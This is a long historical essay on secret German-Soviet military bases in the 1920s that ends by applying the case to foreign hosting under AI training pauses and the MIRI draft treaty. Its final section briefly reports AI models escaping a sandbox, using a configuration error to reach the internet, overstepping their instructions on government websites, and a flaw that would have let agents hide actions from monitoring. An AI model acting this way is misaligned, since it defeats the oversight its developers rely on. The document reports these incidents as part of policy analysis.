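By 1930 people outside the government could check parts of the secret against the army list, a public document from which the ministry struck officers bound for Russia. Melville noticed that officers often retired with a promotion and later reappeared on the active list in the higher rank. Anyone who compared several years' lists could have drawn up a set of names.

That summer an officer called Amlinger died in an air crash in Russia, and his widow killed herself. The press first reported that he had died in a horse race. When the truth came out, the ministry said that he had retired on 1 July with the rank of captain. According to Melville, it had also claimed that he left the army because of his age, although he was only in his thirties. Melville reported the affair in London's *Sunday Referee* on 31 August. The *Echo de Paris* then named other officers who had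 been in Moscow, and the ministry replied that they had all left the army years before. One of them was a General Ludwig, who the French newspaper said was in Moscow in January and February 1929. According to the army list, he did not retire until 1 May of that year.

In a memorandum of September 1930, Mertens, a pacifist living in Geneva, also reported that twenty German transport and sports aircraft, converted for military use, had flown to Russia in 1929. For some he gave the registration, crew and departure date. An Albatros L 78 registered D 1127, for example, had left on 10 July with a pilot called Thuis. He thought the aircraft were going to Soviet manoeuvres, but the dates fit the summer testing season at Lipetsk, which is a likelier destination for most of them. Mertens had these details even though the army flew its aircraft to Lipetsk nonstop and at great height, which is hard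 to reconcile with Speidel's claim about the disguise.

Members of the Reichstag openly discussed the army's close relations with the Red Army. In the budget debate of 22 May 1930, the Social Democrat Georg Schöpflin said that these relations were generally known, and that people abroad had known of them much earlier than the Reichstag had. Joseph Ersing of the Centre Party treated the visits of German officers to Russia and Russian officers to Germany as an ordinary policy question. Rothfels names Ersing among the few deputies whom the army had told about the secret budget, which may explain his calm.

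Speidel's claim is true in a narrow sense. None of these disclosures gave a proper account of how Lipetsk worked, what it taught or which aircraft it tested, and none forced the school to stop. Even so, the ministry spent years issuing denials. Schleicher, who had lent his flat for the first meetings with the Soviets, is said to have been sceptical about the whole policy because he had so much to deny and smooth over.

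### What foreign governments knew

British, French and Polish officials knew much of this before the newspapers reported it. French officers in Germany were reporting on Junkers's Russian business in 1923. By early 1926 the British and the French knew about GEFU. In the aircraft talks in Paris that spring, the British pressed hardest for guarantees against another venture like Fili, but the Allies still lifted most of their limits on German civil aircraft.

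Poland had the most to fear and, through its informant in the motor transport inspectorate, knew the most about the tank school, though its analysts put the school in the wrong town. Its government could not easily have used this in public, because proving the case would have put the informant in Berlin at risk, and Poland would have been asking Britain and France to reopen a quarrel they had just settled.

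Anyone who relied on published sources had to pick a few true reports out of many false ones. In his 1932 book, Melville named Lipetsk as a place where German officers trained as pilots, and described a camp near Kazan with German instructors. Both reports were correct in outline. But he also wrote that about 800 German officers were in Russia at the time, and that Krupp had moved the centre of its production there. Lipetsk never held more than about 300 Germans at once, and most of the Krupp factories he described do not appear in the work of later historians.

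His shipping figures show how such errors can arise. He lists 2,163 tons of "tanks" among the goods shipped from German ports to Russia in 1923. If each weighed seven tons, like a light tank of the time, that would be about 300 vehicles, more than twice as many as the Red Army had four years later. The same ships carried thousands of tons of petrol and lubricants, so the "tanks" may well have been fuel containers.

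The *Manchester Guardian* itself came to doubt the story. When it reviewed Melville's book in 1932, its Berlin correspondent questioned whether the Russian connection still existed, although all three bases were still open.

### Detection or response

Until about 1925 the Allies' main problem was detection. They knew something about Junkers, but the Commission was almost shut out of its work in 1923. When the Fokkers left Stettin in crates, nobody outside the German and Soviet armies seems to have known what they were for.

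After that the Allied governments had enough to act on, and they had recently shown that they could act. In the winter of 1924–25 the Commission carried out a general inspection and reported a long list of violations inside Germany. In response, the Allies kept their troops in the Cologne area beyond January 1925, when the treaty would otherwise have required them to withdraw. The troops stayed for another year, until Germany had met many of the Allies' demands.

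Germany accepted its western frontiers in the Locarno treaties of October 1925 and joined the League of Nations in September 1926. On 12 December 1926, ten days after the *Guardian*'s article, the Allied foreign ministers agreed with Germany in Geneva to withdraw the Commission at the end of January, although two disputes were still open, over fortifications on Germany's eastern border and over its trade in war material. The ministers did not require Germany to explain what its army had been doing in Russia as a condition of the withdrawal. Scheidemann's speech came four days after the decision, but the ministers could still have reconsidered it in the six weeks before the Commission left.

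According to HistoryNet, the Allies stayed silent because none of them wanted to provoke a crisis over what looked like minor breaches. The breaches that newspapers had proved by then did look fairly minor: an aircraft factory that had failed, a gas works that had never opened and a few shiploads of shells. The flying school was more serious, but the evidence for it was weaker. Because detection was incomplete, governments that did not want a quarrel could avoid one more easily.

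Better evidence would probably not have changed the Allies' minds. The disclosures became more specific after 1928, with registrations, names and a court verdict, but the Allies did no more than they had in 1926, even though their troops in the Rhineland gave them something to bargain with until mid-1930. From 1927 only the League's Council, where Germany now had a permanent seat, could order an investigation in Germany, and it never did.

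The work in Russia grew after the scandal. Tomka opened in 1928 and Kama in 1929, and Lipetsk reached its largest size in 1931. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister who had negotiated Locarno and the Commission's withdrawal, shared the Nobel Peace Prize for 1926 with his French counterpart, Aristide Briand. The American historian Raymond Sontag, who had seen the German files, later wrote that Stresemann knew about the rearmament, "first in Russia, then in Germany".

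## What each side gained, and how the bases closed in 1933

When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, Germany still had no official air force. According to Speidel, it had about 450 trained flyers, most of them officers, and a matching number of skilled ground crew. It also had six tested aircraft types ready for production, and manuals for training and combat. A group of air specialists in the defence ministry soon became the general staff of the Luftwaffe, the new German air force.

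### What 450 flyers amounted to

Only about half of the 450 had trained at Lipetsk, which produced some 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers. The other 230 or so, pilots and observers for reconnaissance units, had trained in Germany. Speidel gives Russia some credit for them as well, because their training drew on what the Germans had learned at Lipetsk. That is fair for the observers, whose course had moved from Lipetsk to Braunschweig, but probably less so for pilots who had learned to fly at civilian schools.

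According to the University of Notre Dame's summary of Johnson's book, Hitler took over an army of 100,000 men with only a few dozen combat vehicles, and by 1939 he had almost 4 million men and thousands of tanks and aircraft. When the war began, the Luftwaffe had roughly 4,000 front-line aircraft and the army more than 3,000 tanks. Speidel's 450 men could have crewed only about a ninth of those aircraft even with one man in each, and a bomber needed four or five. Kama had supplied the tank force with 21 German graduates and ten experimental vehicles.

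The aircraft types did not last long either. By 1939 newer designs had replaced nearly all of them.

But a new air force needs teachers before it needs large numbers of pilots. A hundred instructors with ten pupils each would train a thousand pilots a year. Without Lipetsk, the only Germans who knew fighter combat in 1933 would have been men who had last practised it in 1918. Speidel says the school's graduates needed only a very short conversion course before they could fly the most modern fighters.

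Lipetsk was less useful for bombers, which became a large part of the Luftwaffe. The army's secret plans before 1933 provided for fighter, reconnaissance and courier units, all meant for defence. The observers at Lipetsk practised bombing, but less than navigation, radio, photography and gunnery.

### How much Germany owed to the Russian bases

Johnson makes the strongest claim for the bases' importance. In the Notre Dame summary he argues that without the secret work Germany "would not have been capable of starting a war", and that almost every tank it had at the start of the war was based on engineering done in the Soviet Union. The book seems more careful. The Moscow historian Michael Mints, in *Рец. на* ("Review of", 2023), reports that in Johnson's account German firms designed the war's tanks and aircraft after 1933 and never tested them in Russia. But the designers relied heavily on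 what Germans had learned at Kama and Lipetsk.

Johnson's best example is the tank turret. The Panzer III and Panzer IV had room in the turret for a commander, a gunner and a loader, so the commander could concentrate on directing the tank. In the French Char B1 and Somua S35, the commander also had to load and fire the gun. All the German tanks had radios, while the French relied mainly on signal flags. Johnson traces the larger turret and the radios to the trials at Kama, and thinks they largely explain why German tank units did better than French ones in 1940.

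The radios are the stronger part of this argument, because only about a quarter of the tanks Germany sent west in May 1940 were Panzer IIIs and IVs. Most of the others were small Panzer Is and IIs, in which the commander fired the guns himself, as in the French tanks.

The Germans gained from Tomka by learning the limits of gas weapons. Johnson argues that the trials convinced them that they could not use gas in a short war of movement, and that gas attacks on cities from the air would cost too much and achieve too little. Officers who remembered the gas war of 1914–18 might otherwise have planned to repeat it. The army kept testing gas at Raubkammer, but after Tomka it did not build its plans around gas.

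Johnson also counts several hundred German officers who trained in the Soviet Union at one time or another, when the whole officer corps had only 4,000 members. He concludes that only the Soviet connection gave Germany enough young professional pilots and tank men by the early 1930s. This is plausible for fighter pilots but much harder to believe for tank men, because Kama's 21 graduates were a tiny group even by the standards of the small Reichswehr.

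But only about a tenth of the secret arms money went to the Soviet Union, and at least half of the air money stayed in Germany. German firms had also built the tanks used at Kama at home.

Spending is a poor measure of Lipetsk's value, though, because the school provided only the last stage of training. Speidel argues that without it, the earlier stages would not have produced a single military pilot. But Germany could probably have brought fighter training home fairly quickly after 1933, as it did with everything else. The army had already moved the observer course home in 1931, and there is no sign that any foreign government objected. The bases therefore gave Germany a head start, perhaps of a few years in fighter tactics and aircraft testing and less in tanks.

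Johnson thinks a head start was enough to change history. As Mints summarises him, Germany rearmed so quickly after 1933 that Britain and France could not respond in time. They lost confidence in their own strength, which was one reason for appeasement, their policy of making concessions to Hitler to avoid war. Hitler expected his advantage to disappear in the early 1940s, so he hurried into war with Poland.

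That may well be right about the late 1930s, but most of the speed came from what the Nazi government did after 1933. It brought in conscription, spent enormous sums on arms and put the factories to work. From March 1935 it rearmed openly, so Britain and France had four years to react.

Johnson puts his case more moderately in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024). He calls the outbreak of the war "in significant part a product" of German-Soviet cooperation, in which he includes the 1939 pact. He also describes how badly the victors of 1918 worked together. A treaty of alliance between Britain and France was almost ready to sign in 1922 when the French prime minister resigned, and it was never concluded. British planners were soon preparing, reluctantly, for a possible war against France. If Britain and France had worked together, they could have stopped German rearmament in the mid-1930s,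 whatever the Germans had learned at Lipetsk.

### What the Soviets got

Speidel complained that military ideas passed only from the Germans to the Russians. The Reichswehr gave Moscow its regulations, tactical studies and even plans for secret rearmament, documents that it kept from most of its own officers. Soviet generals and staff officers attended the disguised general staff course in Berlin. HistoryNet calls the course probably the finest for advanced officers in the world, and says that German staff officers also taught at Soviet academies. According to Speidel, the Soviet students learned the German regulations better than most of their German classmates, though he thought they knew them more by heart than in depth.

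The Germans never managed to join a Soviet staff ride, an exercise in which officers work through a campaign on the ground where they might fight it. From 1925 they could watch Red Army manoeuvres, at first in civilian clothes and posing as a delegation of German Communist workers, but they saw only what their hosts had arranged to show them.

The same happened with aircraft. After the trials of 1931 the Germans showed a Soviet commission all their new warplanes and let Soviet pilots fly them. By then, experts from the Soviet aviation research institute, TsAGI, had begun to attend the tests for the whole season. The Soviets put on a large display only once, at the Khodynka airfield near Moscow, and Speidel thought most of it belonged in a museum. The Germans knew about newer Soviet aircraft and kept asking to see them. The Soviets would agree, then cite an unforeseen difficulty at the last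 moment. They also promised mock combat between German and Soviet fighters, postponed it and finally cancelled it.

In the early years the Soviets had little worth showing. When a German remarked on how simple their aircraft were, a senior Soviet air officer answered that the planes had to suit the available pilots and would improve as the pilots did, because nobody could put primitive people into complicated machines.

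Johnson used six Russian archives, according to Mints, so his work is a good check on Speidel. It supports much of the complaint. In War on the Rocks, he writes that the Soviet air force learned tactics from German instructors, copied German designs and stole blueprints when it wanted more than the Germans offered. But he adds that the Germans got the ideas for paratroopers and dive bombers from the Soviet air force, which Speidel doesn't mention. If Johnson is right, Speidel exaggerated in calling the exchange of military ideas entirely one-sided.

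Speidel's complaint also leaves out the most valuable thing the Soviets supplied, a place where the Germans could work without inspection. He admits this at the end of his memoir, where he writes that the Red Army got mainly theory, while the Reichswehr got the chance to test its ideas, which was what it had come for.

The Soviet gains from Kama are hard to measure. Johnson quotes a Red Army officer who reported that the work there had led the Soviets to redesign most of their armoured vehicles. Yet the tanks they were mass-producing by 1931 followed British and American models. The officer may have been thinking of parts such as gun mountings and sights, or he may have wanted to justify the money and men his army had committed at Kazan.

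The Soviets also ignored some of the school's lessons, although they had sent far more men to Kama than the Germans had. As late as 1941 they fitted radios only in the tanks of company commanders and above, and in most of their tanks the commander was also the gunner. Their factories were building tanks by the thousand, so adding radios and larger turrets would have cost them much more than it cost an army with ten tanks.

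The Soviets gained more from the failed factories. Fili became aircraft plant no. 22, and around 1930 it was the only plant in the Soviet Union that built heavy bombers. After the Second World War it turned to spacecraft, and it is now the Khrunichev space centre. Bersol, where the Germans had never got production going, was delivering tens of thousands of gas shells a month by 1932 and four tonnes of mustard gas a day by 1936. Johnson therefore rejects the usual view that the two ventures failed. He also defends Fili's output under Junkers, which he puts at 150 aircraft, because the whole Soviet air force had only 173 working aircraft in 1924.

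The plant disappointed while Junkers ran it and succeeded once the Soviets brought in their own management and designs, so its later success is compatible with Sobolev's view that the concession held Soviet aviation back.

The Soviet Union would have rearmed without any of this. Samuelson's *Soviet Defence Industry Planning* (1996) uses Soviet economic, military and party archives to trace the growth of the arms industry from 1926 to 1937. Samuelson focuses on the threats that Soviet leaders feared, the army's demands for a future war and the five-year plans. None of his nine chapters is about German help. His subject is planning rather than technology, so this proves little by itself, but it suggests that the bases had no great influence on how many tanks and aircraft the Soviets decided to build. Mints adds that Stalin's purchases of German machinery for his new factories were ordinary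 trade.

The contacts later harmed both armies. Johnson argues that they indirectly helped provoke the purges of 1937 and 1938, in which Stalin's police arrested or shot thousands of Soviet officers. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the Soviet commanders who had visited Kama, was among the first to die, on a false charge of working for Germany. Many German officers came home from Russia with contempt for the Soviet state, its people and its army. In Johnson's view, this contributed to the crimes they later committed there and to their belief in 1941 that they could defeat the Soviet Union quickly.

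### Who ended the cooperation

The Reichswehr wanted to keep the bases after Hitler took power. Nobody in Berlin yet knew how fast or how openly Germany would rearm, and Speidel writes that until the army could train and test at home, it needed Russia more than ever. The Soviets didn't seem to want a break either. At Lipetsk, the summer of 1933 went as planned, with the usual fighter course and tests. But that same summer, Hitler ordered the army to end all military links with the Soviet Union.

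Herbert von Dirksen, a former German ambassador in Moscow, gave a different account in his 1949 memoirs, writing that the Soviets had taken the initiative. In a note to Speidel's text, Rothfels clearly preferred Speidel's version for what he called many internal and external reasons, which he did not list. He allowed that Dirksen might sincerely have believed his own account, since the Soviets may have wanted it to look that way to the diplomats. The two versions also differ over General von Bockelberg's mission to the Soviet Union, which Speidel thought could only have been a courtesy visit to calm the Soviets.

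Johnson's work favours Speidel's account. According to the Notre Dame summary, Hitler ordered the bases closed. In War on the Rocks, Johnson explains that Hitler disliked the Soviet Union and no longer saw any need to hide rearmament abroad. Mints reports Johnson's finding that the Soviet leaders were as interested in continuing as the German officers and diplomats were. But the Soviets sent only three or four men to Kama in 1933, down from a hundred the year before, so they may already have been preparing for the end. Most likely, Hitler gave the order when the Soviets were losing interest, and they did little to resist it.

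### Leaving Lipetsk

The head of the Truppenamt sent Speidel to Russia to close the flying school. Speidel says that this was in the autumn and that the talks dragged on for weeks and months. But *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (Korrell, 2007) dates the German departure to 12 October 1933, so he must have arrived by the end of the summer. He had full powers, but nobody had told him what reason to give the Soviets, what to demand or what he could concede. He suspected that no senior figure in Berlin wanted to be responsible for the outcome.

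The mood at Lipetsk was tense. An unidentified gunman had shot at the German commandant in the dark. Speidel wanted to get the remaining Germans out and take home everything movable that was worth having, but he did not know whether the Soviets would allow either.

The Germans nominally owned everything they had imported, bought in Russia or built on the site, but they could keep only what they could carry away, and for that they needed Soviet trains. They had to write off the hangars, workshops, living quarters and hospital from the start, although they had spent millions of marks on them.

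Speidel negotiated with the Soviet liaison officer, an air force colonel who had looked after the German colony. Whenever they seemed to have agreed, the colonel started over. The main obstacle was the test aircraft, which both sides wanted badly. These were improved versions of the 1931 models, and Germany meant to begin its air rearmament with them. Speidel had no contact with Berlin and could only guess from the colonel's behaviour that relations between the two governments were getting worse.

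Speidel broke off the talks and went over the colonel's head to the air force command in Moscow. The Soviets refused to let him use his own aircraft, and for the first time he travelled under a strong guard of secret police. An air force general, whom he found straightforward and generous, decided that the Germans could take everything movable, including the test aircraft, and the Soviets would keep the airfield and its buildings. Speidel also left them the school's old Fokkers, which were in no condition to fly to Germany. The Soviets provided trains and ships, and over the following weeks the Germans packed up and left without trouble.

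Speidel had got nearly everything he could have hoped for, but only because a Soviet general chose to help. If the general had refused, Germany would have lost its newest warplanes. It would have had no court to appeal to, and it could not have complained in public because it had never admitted that the school existed. The drawings were safe in Germany, so losing the planes would probably have delayed production rather than prevented it.

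The Germans had felt this dependence earlier, in smaller ways. The Soviets had shown little interest in the observer course, but they were plainly alarmed when the Germans moved it home, and the next year they asked for it back. They also demanded that the Reichswehr train whole formations of night bombers in Russia, which the two sides had never discussed. Speidel thought the Soviets suspected Germany of hiding such bombers, though it had none. The Germans refused both requests and promised instead to do more testing at Lipetsk, which they wanted to do anyway. They could bargain like this as long as the Soviets hoped to learn more from them, but by the autumn of 1933 the Germans were leaving and had little left to offer.

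The Germans could not take back what the Soviets already knew. Soviet mechanics had serviced the German aircraft, Soviet pilots had flown them, and Soviet staff officers had read the plans for the secret air force. The Control Commission had never seen nearly as much. Hitler's government, which treated the Soviet Union as its chief enemy, therefore began to rearm with aircraft that the Soviet air force had examined in detail.

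A Soviet reconnaissance unit shared the airfield at Lipetsk until the summer of 1929, when the air force moved it to the Far East. According to Korrell, the Red Army opened its own training centre there after the Germans left, and the centre still existed under another name when he wrote in 2007.

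## Foreign hosting under an AI training pause

In early December 2026, no law or treaty required AI developers to stop training large models. The closest equivalent in the United States was a pact that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), the pact has no penalties and leaves the companies to police themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training that year, but on their own terms and only for weeks.

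### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI paused twice, first after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer runs and tests a model. On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own post *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a narrower pause. For two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

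The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, dates the decision to Friday 25 September, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had overstepped their instructions on US government websites. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after it stopped, which would put the start of the pause at 20 September. Perhaps OpenAI halted the affected run first and the others later.

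OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

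Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced his company's pause in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as the second part of a September essay that called for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main paragraph. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by "at least six weeks", from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

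UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued inside Anthropic during the delay, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with security by January. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributes the difference to competition and investors.

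Each company decided what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's delay covered pretraining, so an inspector checking both would have needed two definitions of a pause.

The reported terms refer to models and stages of training, not to partners, affiliates or sites abroad. A promise about a company's own models should still cover runs on rented chips abroad. That makes it geographically broader than the Versailles ban on making tanks and gas, which applied "in Germany". But the promise doesn't cover an investor or partner that trains its own model, and nobody outside the company can be sure that it has listed every run.

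### Renting chips abroad

Developers already train models in other countries for commercial reasons. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could rent advanced Nvidia chips. That June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from another Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives and used rented servers there. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources.

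No pause was in force in either case. American export rules restricted the sale of such chips to China, but they generally did not stop a Chinese company from renting them in a third country. For an inspector, the cases show that the presence of a foreign customer in a data centre is not evidence of wrongdoing. An engineer who rents computers abroad needs no cover, unlike a German officer at a Soviet airfield in the 1920s, whose presence was suspicious in itself and who therefore needed a false occupation in his passport.

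### Who the draft agreement binds

The most developed proposal for a binding pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used for its V3 model. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues offer these terms as an example and admit that the political will for them does not exist.

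The treaty binds governments most clearly. Under Article I, a member state may not develop superintelligence "by any means", and under Article IV it may not itself conduct runs above the limits. Both rules also apply abroad. A treaty worded like this would plainly have prohibited Lipetsk, which the German army ran itself.

The draft is less clear about private companies. A member state must prevent forbidden runs within its borders and by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but the draft doesn't define jurisdiction. International law lets a state regulate its citizens and the companies registered there even when they act abroad. But a subsidiary registered in another country normally counts as a company of that country, so a government that wanted to ignore its runs could say in good faith that it had no authority over it. Junkers's factory at Fili was a private German business on a Soviet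 concession, and a modern equivalent would fall into this gap.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member to apply its criminal law to what its own nationals do anywhere in the world. A similar clause in a pause agreement would narrow the gap left by foreign hosting. Scher and colleagues borrow the convention's inspections and dispute procedure, but not this duty. Such a clause works against a company that is hiding from its government, but not against a government that is itself involved, as Article 179 of the Versailles treaty showed.

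The draft covers foreign hosting well if the host is also a member. A training run on the host's soil is within its jurisdiction, whoever pays for it. Article VIII also forbids members to help with prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching" and several other means. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and all three states are responsible. The German navy's submarine office in The Hague had a similar arrangement, but nobody was answerable for all of it.

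That article covers research, however, and a large training run isn't always research. A developer could break the FLOP limit in Article IV by using known methods on a bigger scale, without discovering anything. The drafters could easily close this gap by adding training runs to the list.

### Countries that stay out

A state that doesn't join would be in the Soviet Union's position in 1922, with no limits of its own and no duty to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues try to ensure that such a state has little to offer as a host. Under their draft, members need special permission to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members, and requests are denied by default. Even between members, a government must give 14 days' notice before chips move, and the coalition's technical body must approve the transfer.

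Under the MIRI draft, both the seller and the shipment would need approval, and inspectors could watch the shipment leave. The Versailles powers had no comparable controls, so the Germans could buy Fokker aircraft in the Netherlands and send them to Leningrad without asking anyone.

Chips already in a non-member country when the agreement starts would stay there, outside its rules. According to the commentary, AI chips usually last only a few years, so without new supplies that stock should run down. This makes the first years the most dangerous. The reasoning assumes that the ban on sales holds, but Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American controls.

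The rules on renting chips cover customers in non-member countries, who could still rent them inside the coalition, where inspectors would monitor the work. The drafters suggest ending this access if necessary. No clause specifically covers a company from a member country renting chips outside the coalition, though the general duty in Article I not to "permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) may apply. Since Southeast Asian data centres already serve foreign developers, this is the most likely modern equivalent of Fili and should have its own clause.

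Staff could move more freely than chips. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers who used to work on restricted topics, checks on where they are employed and auditors inside high-risk organisations. It doesn't ban emigration, and a free country could hardly agree to such a ban.

Some tracking of AI researchers is possible because there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. If a few dozen of those took jobs in the same small country, it would be noticeable, much as Melville was able to spot German officers from the army list. The commentary also mentions a centre set up in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar centre might help, because a ban puts experts out of work and makes them cheap to hire. After 1919,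 some of Germany's gas chemists ended up in the Soviet weapons programme for a similar reason.

### Who may inspect

The MIRI draft gives inspectors continuous access to declared data centres, but much less freedom elsewhere than the Control Commission had in Germany. If a member suspects an undeclared site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected state has to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. A state does not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, and it has a say in who the inspectors are.

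Each inspection also needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or in a friendly country that hosts its companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on that convention, but they reversed this rule.

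The veto may have been unavoidable, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to sign a treaty that lets other states order inspectors into its military sites. But it would do the most harm where hosting is most likely. If China suspected an American company of training a forbidden model in the Gulf, the United States would have to agree to the search, with its own company's reputation and perhaps its own secrets at stake. In 1926 the Allies didn't want to press Germany about Russia because they had just reconciled with Germany, and an American government would have at least as strong a reason to hesitate. If it refused, China would have only its own intelligence services, which the draft allows it to use.

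Non-members don't have to admit inspectors. The Council can ask them for information, and the draft encourages but doesn't require members to look for dangerous work in those countries. A separate agreement could get round this. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues hope for a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, and a non-member that hosts foreign data centres could accept one too. Taiwan agreed because it depended on American protection, and another country would also need a reason.

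If inspection fails, the usual first steps under Article XII of the draft are sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members may then carry out sabotage by cyberattack, seize chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes on the hardware, against members and non-members alike. The other members agree not to treat such action as aggression. No such article existed in the 1920s. The Allies could pressure Germany by keeping troops in the Rhineland, but they had no comparable hold on the Soviet Union.

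The threat would probably deter small states, but it would be much less believable against a nuclear power. The drafters themselves cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons under UN sanctions.

### A global cap and an American law

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft with a similar aim, a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. If the cap applied in every country, developers would have nowhere to move the work. But very few treaties have every state as a member, and India, Pakistan and Israel all built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like the MIRI draft, this one would probably have to deal with states that refuse to sign.

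Amodei's essay, by contrast, starts with one country. He wants Congress to pass a federal law because he thinks voluntary measures will not get every company to comply. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and each release, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed auditors, and give independent assessors the same access as employees.

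Because these duties fall on the company, they suit the problem of foreign hosting. An assessor at headquarters could see contracts, invoices and staff travel records for a data centre in any country. The Control Commission had the right to see comparable papers at GEFU's office in Berlin and apparently never asked for them. Congress would have to state that the law applies abroad, though, because American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless it clearly provides otherwise.

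An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain about six months. The German case is closer to a pause by the United States alone than to the MIRI treaty, because in 1922 Soviet Russia, a large industrial state with its own army and ambitions, stood outside the limits. If the United States and China both joined the treaty, no host of that size would be left outside it, and the main worry would be a member hiding work on its own territory.

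OpenAI's proposal is the hardest to apply abroad. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published it a few hours after Amodei's essay. UA.News describes it as a set of flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. An inspector in a foreign data centre can count chips, but would have to test the finished model to learn how smart it is.

### What a host would gain and risk

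The Soviet Union let the Germans in because it wanted their technology, and it later kept their buildings too. A host country today would earn rent and attract investment in power stations and data centres, which would stay if the customer left. Its engineers would learn to run large clusters. It might also get a copy of the model, with or without the customer's consent, because whoever controls the building has physical access to the machines.

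That last possibility should worry the developer. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to protect its weights, and UA.News reports that it now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder. A company that takes security this seriously would be reluctant to put its best model in a building controlled by a foreign government, with no court to turn to. The Germans accepted the same risk at Lipetsk because they had no alternative site.

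A host's biggest loss would be access to chips. Under the MIRI draft, only members may own large clusters, so a state that stayed out to serve one banned customer would give up its legal business with all the others. It would also risk sanctions or an attack on its data centres. The Soviets ran no comparable risk in the 1920s because they were already outcasts, with little trade or goodwill to lose by helping Germany. A modern state with normal trade has much to lose, so the most likely hosts are states already under sanctions or protected by a great power.

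Foreign hosting could even help enforce a pause. In a note on what to do about members who withdraw, Scher and colleagues mention placing key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it. In 1933, Speidel discovered how much power hosting gives a country when he had to get Germany's newest warplanes out of Lipetsk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Allies imposed the Treaty of Versailles on a defeated Germany and did not accept the same limits themselves. Most Germans thought the treaty was unjust, and officers who broke it could see themselves as patriots. By contrast, the United States and China would enter an AI agreement by choice, accept the limits they imposed on others, and let each other's inspectors in.

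People who learned of a violation might then be more willing to report it. The MIRI draft would void any contract that forbids reporting and offer asylum to those who report and their families. Its drafters argue that governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI was already widespread, so some people inside a secret project would share that fear. This is reasonable, but a secret project would choose staff who don't share it.

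Smaller states could still see the agreement much as the Germans saw Versailles. The Executive Council can amend the treaty by itself, and its amendments bind every member, including those with no vote. A member that objects may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable all its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. A government that joined under pressure might appear to comply while secretly looking for a foreign partner, as Germany did.

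AI training also differs from the work at the German bases, which trained people and tested prototypes over years with very little scarce equipment. A large training run needs many chips but few people, and it can be short. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Lipetsk operated for eight years, which left time for parts of the secret to come out. An inspection system for AI has to find the chips before the run begins, because a month-long investigation may end after the run has finished.

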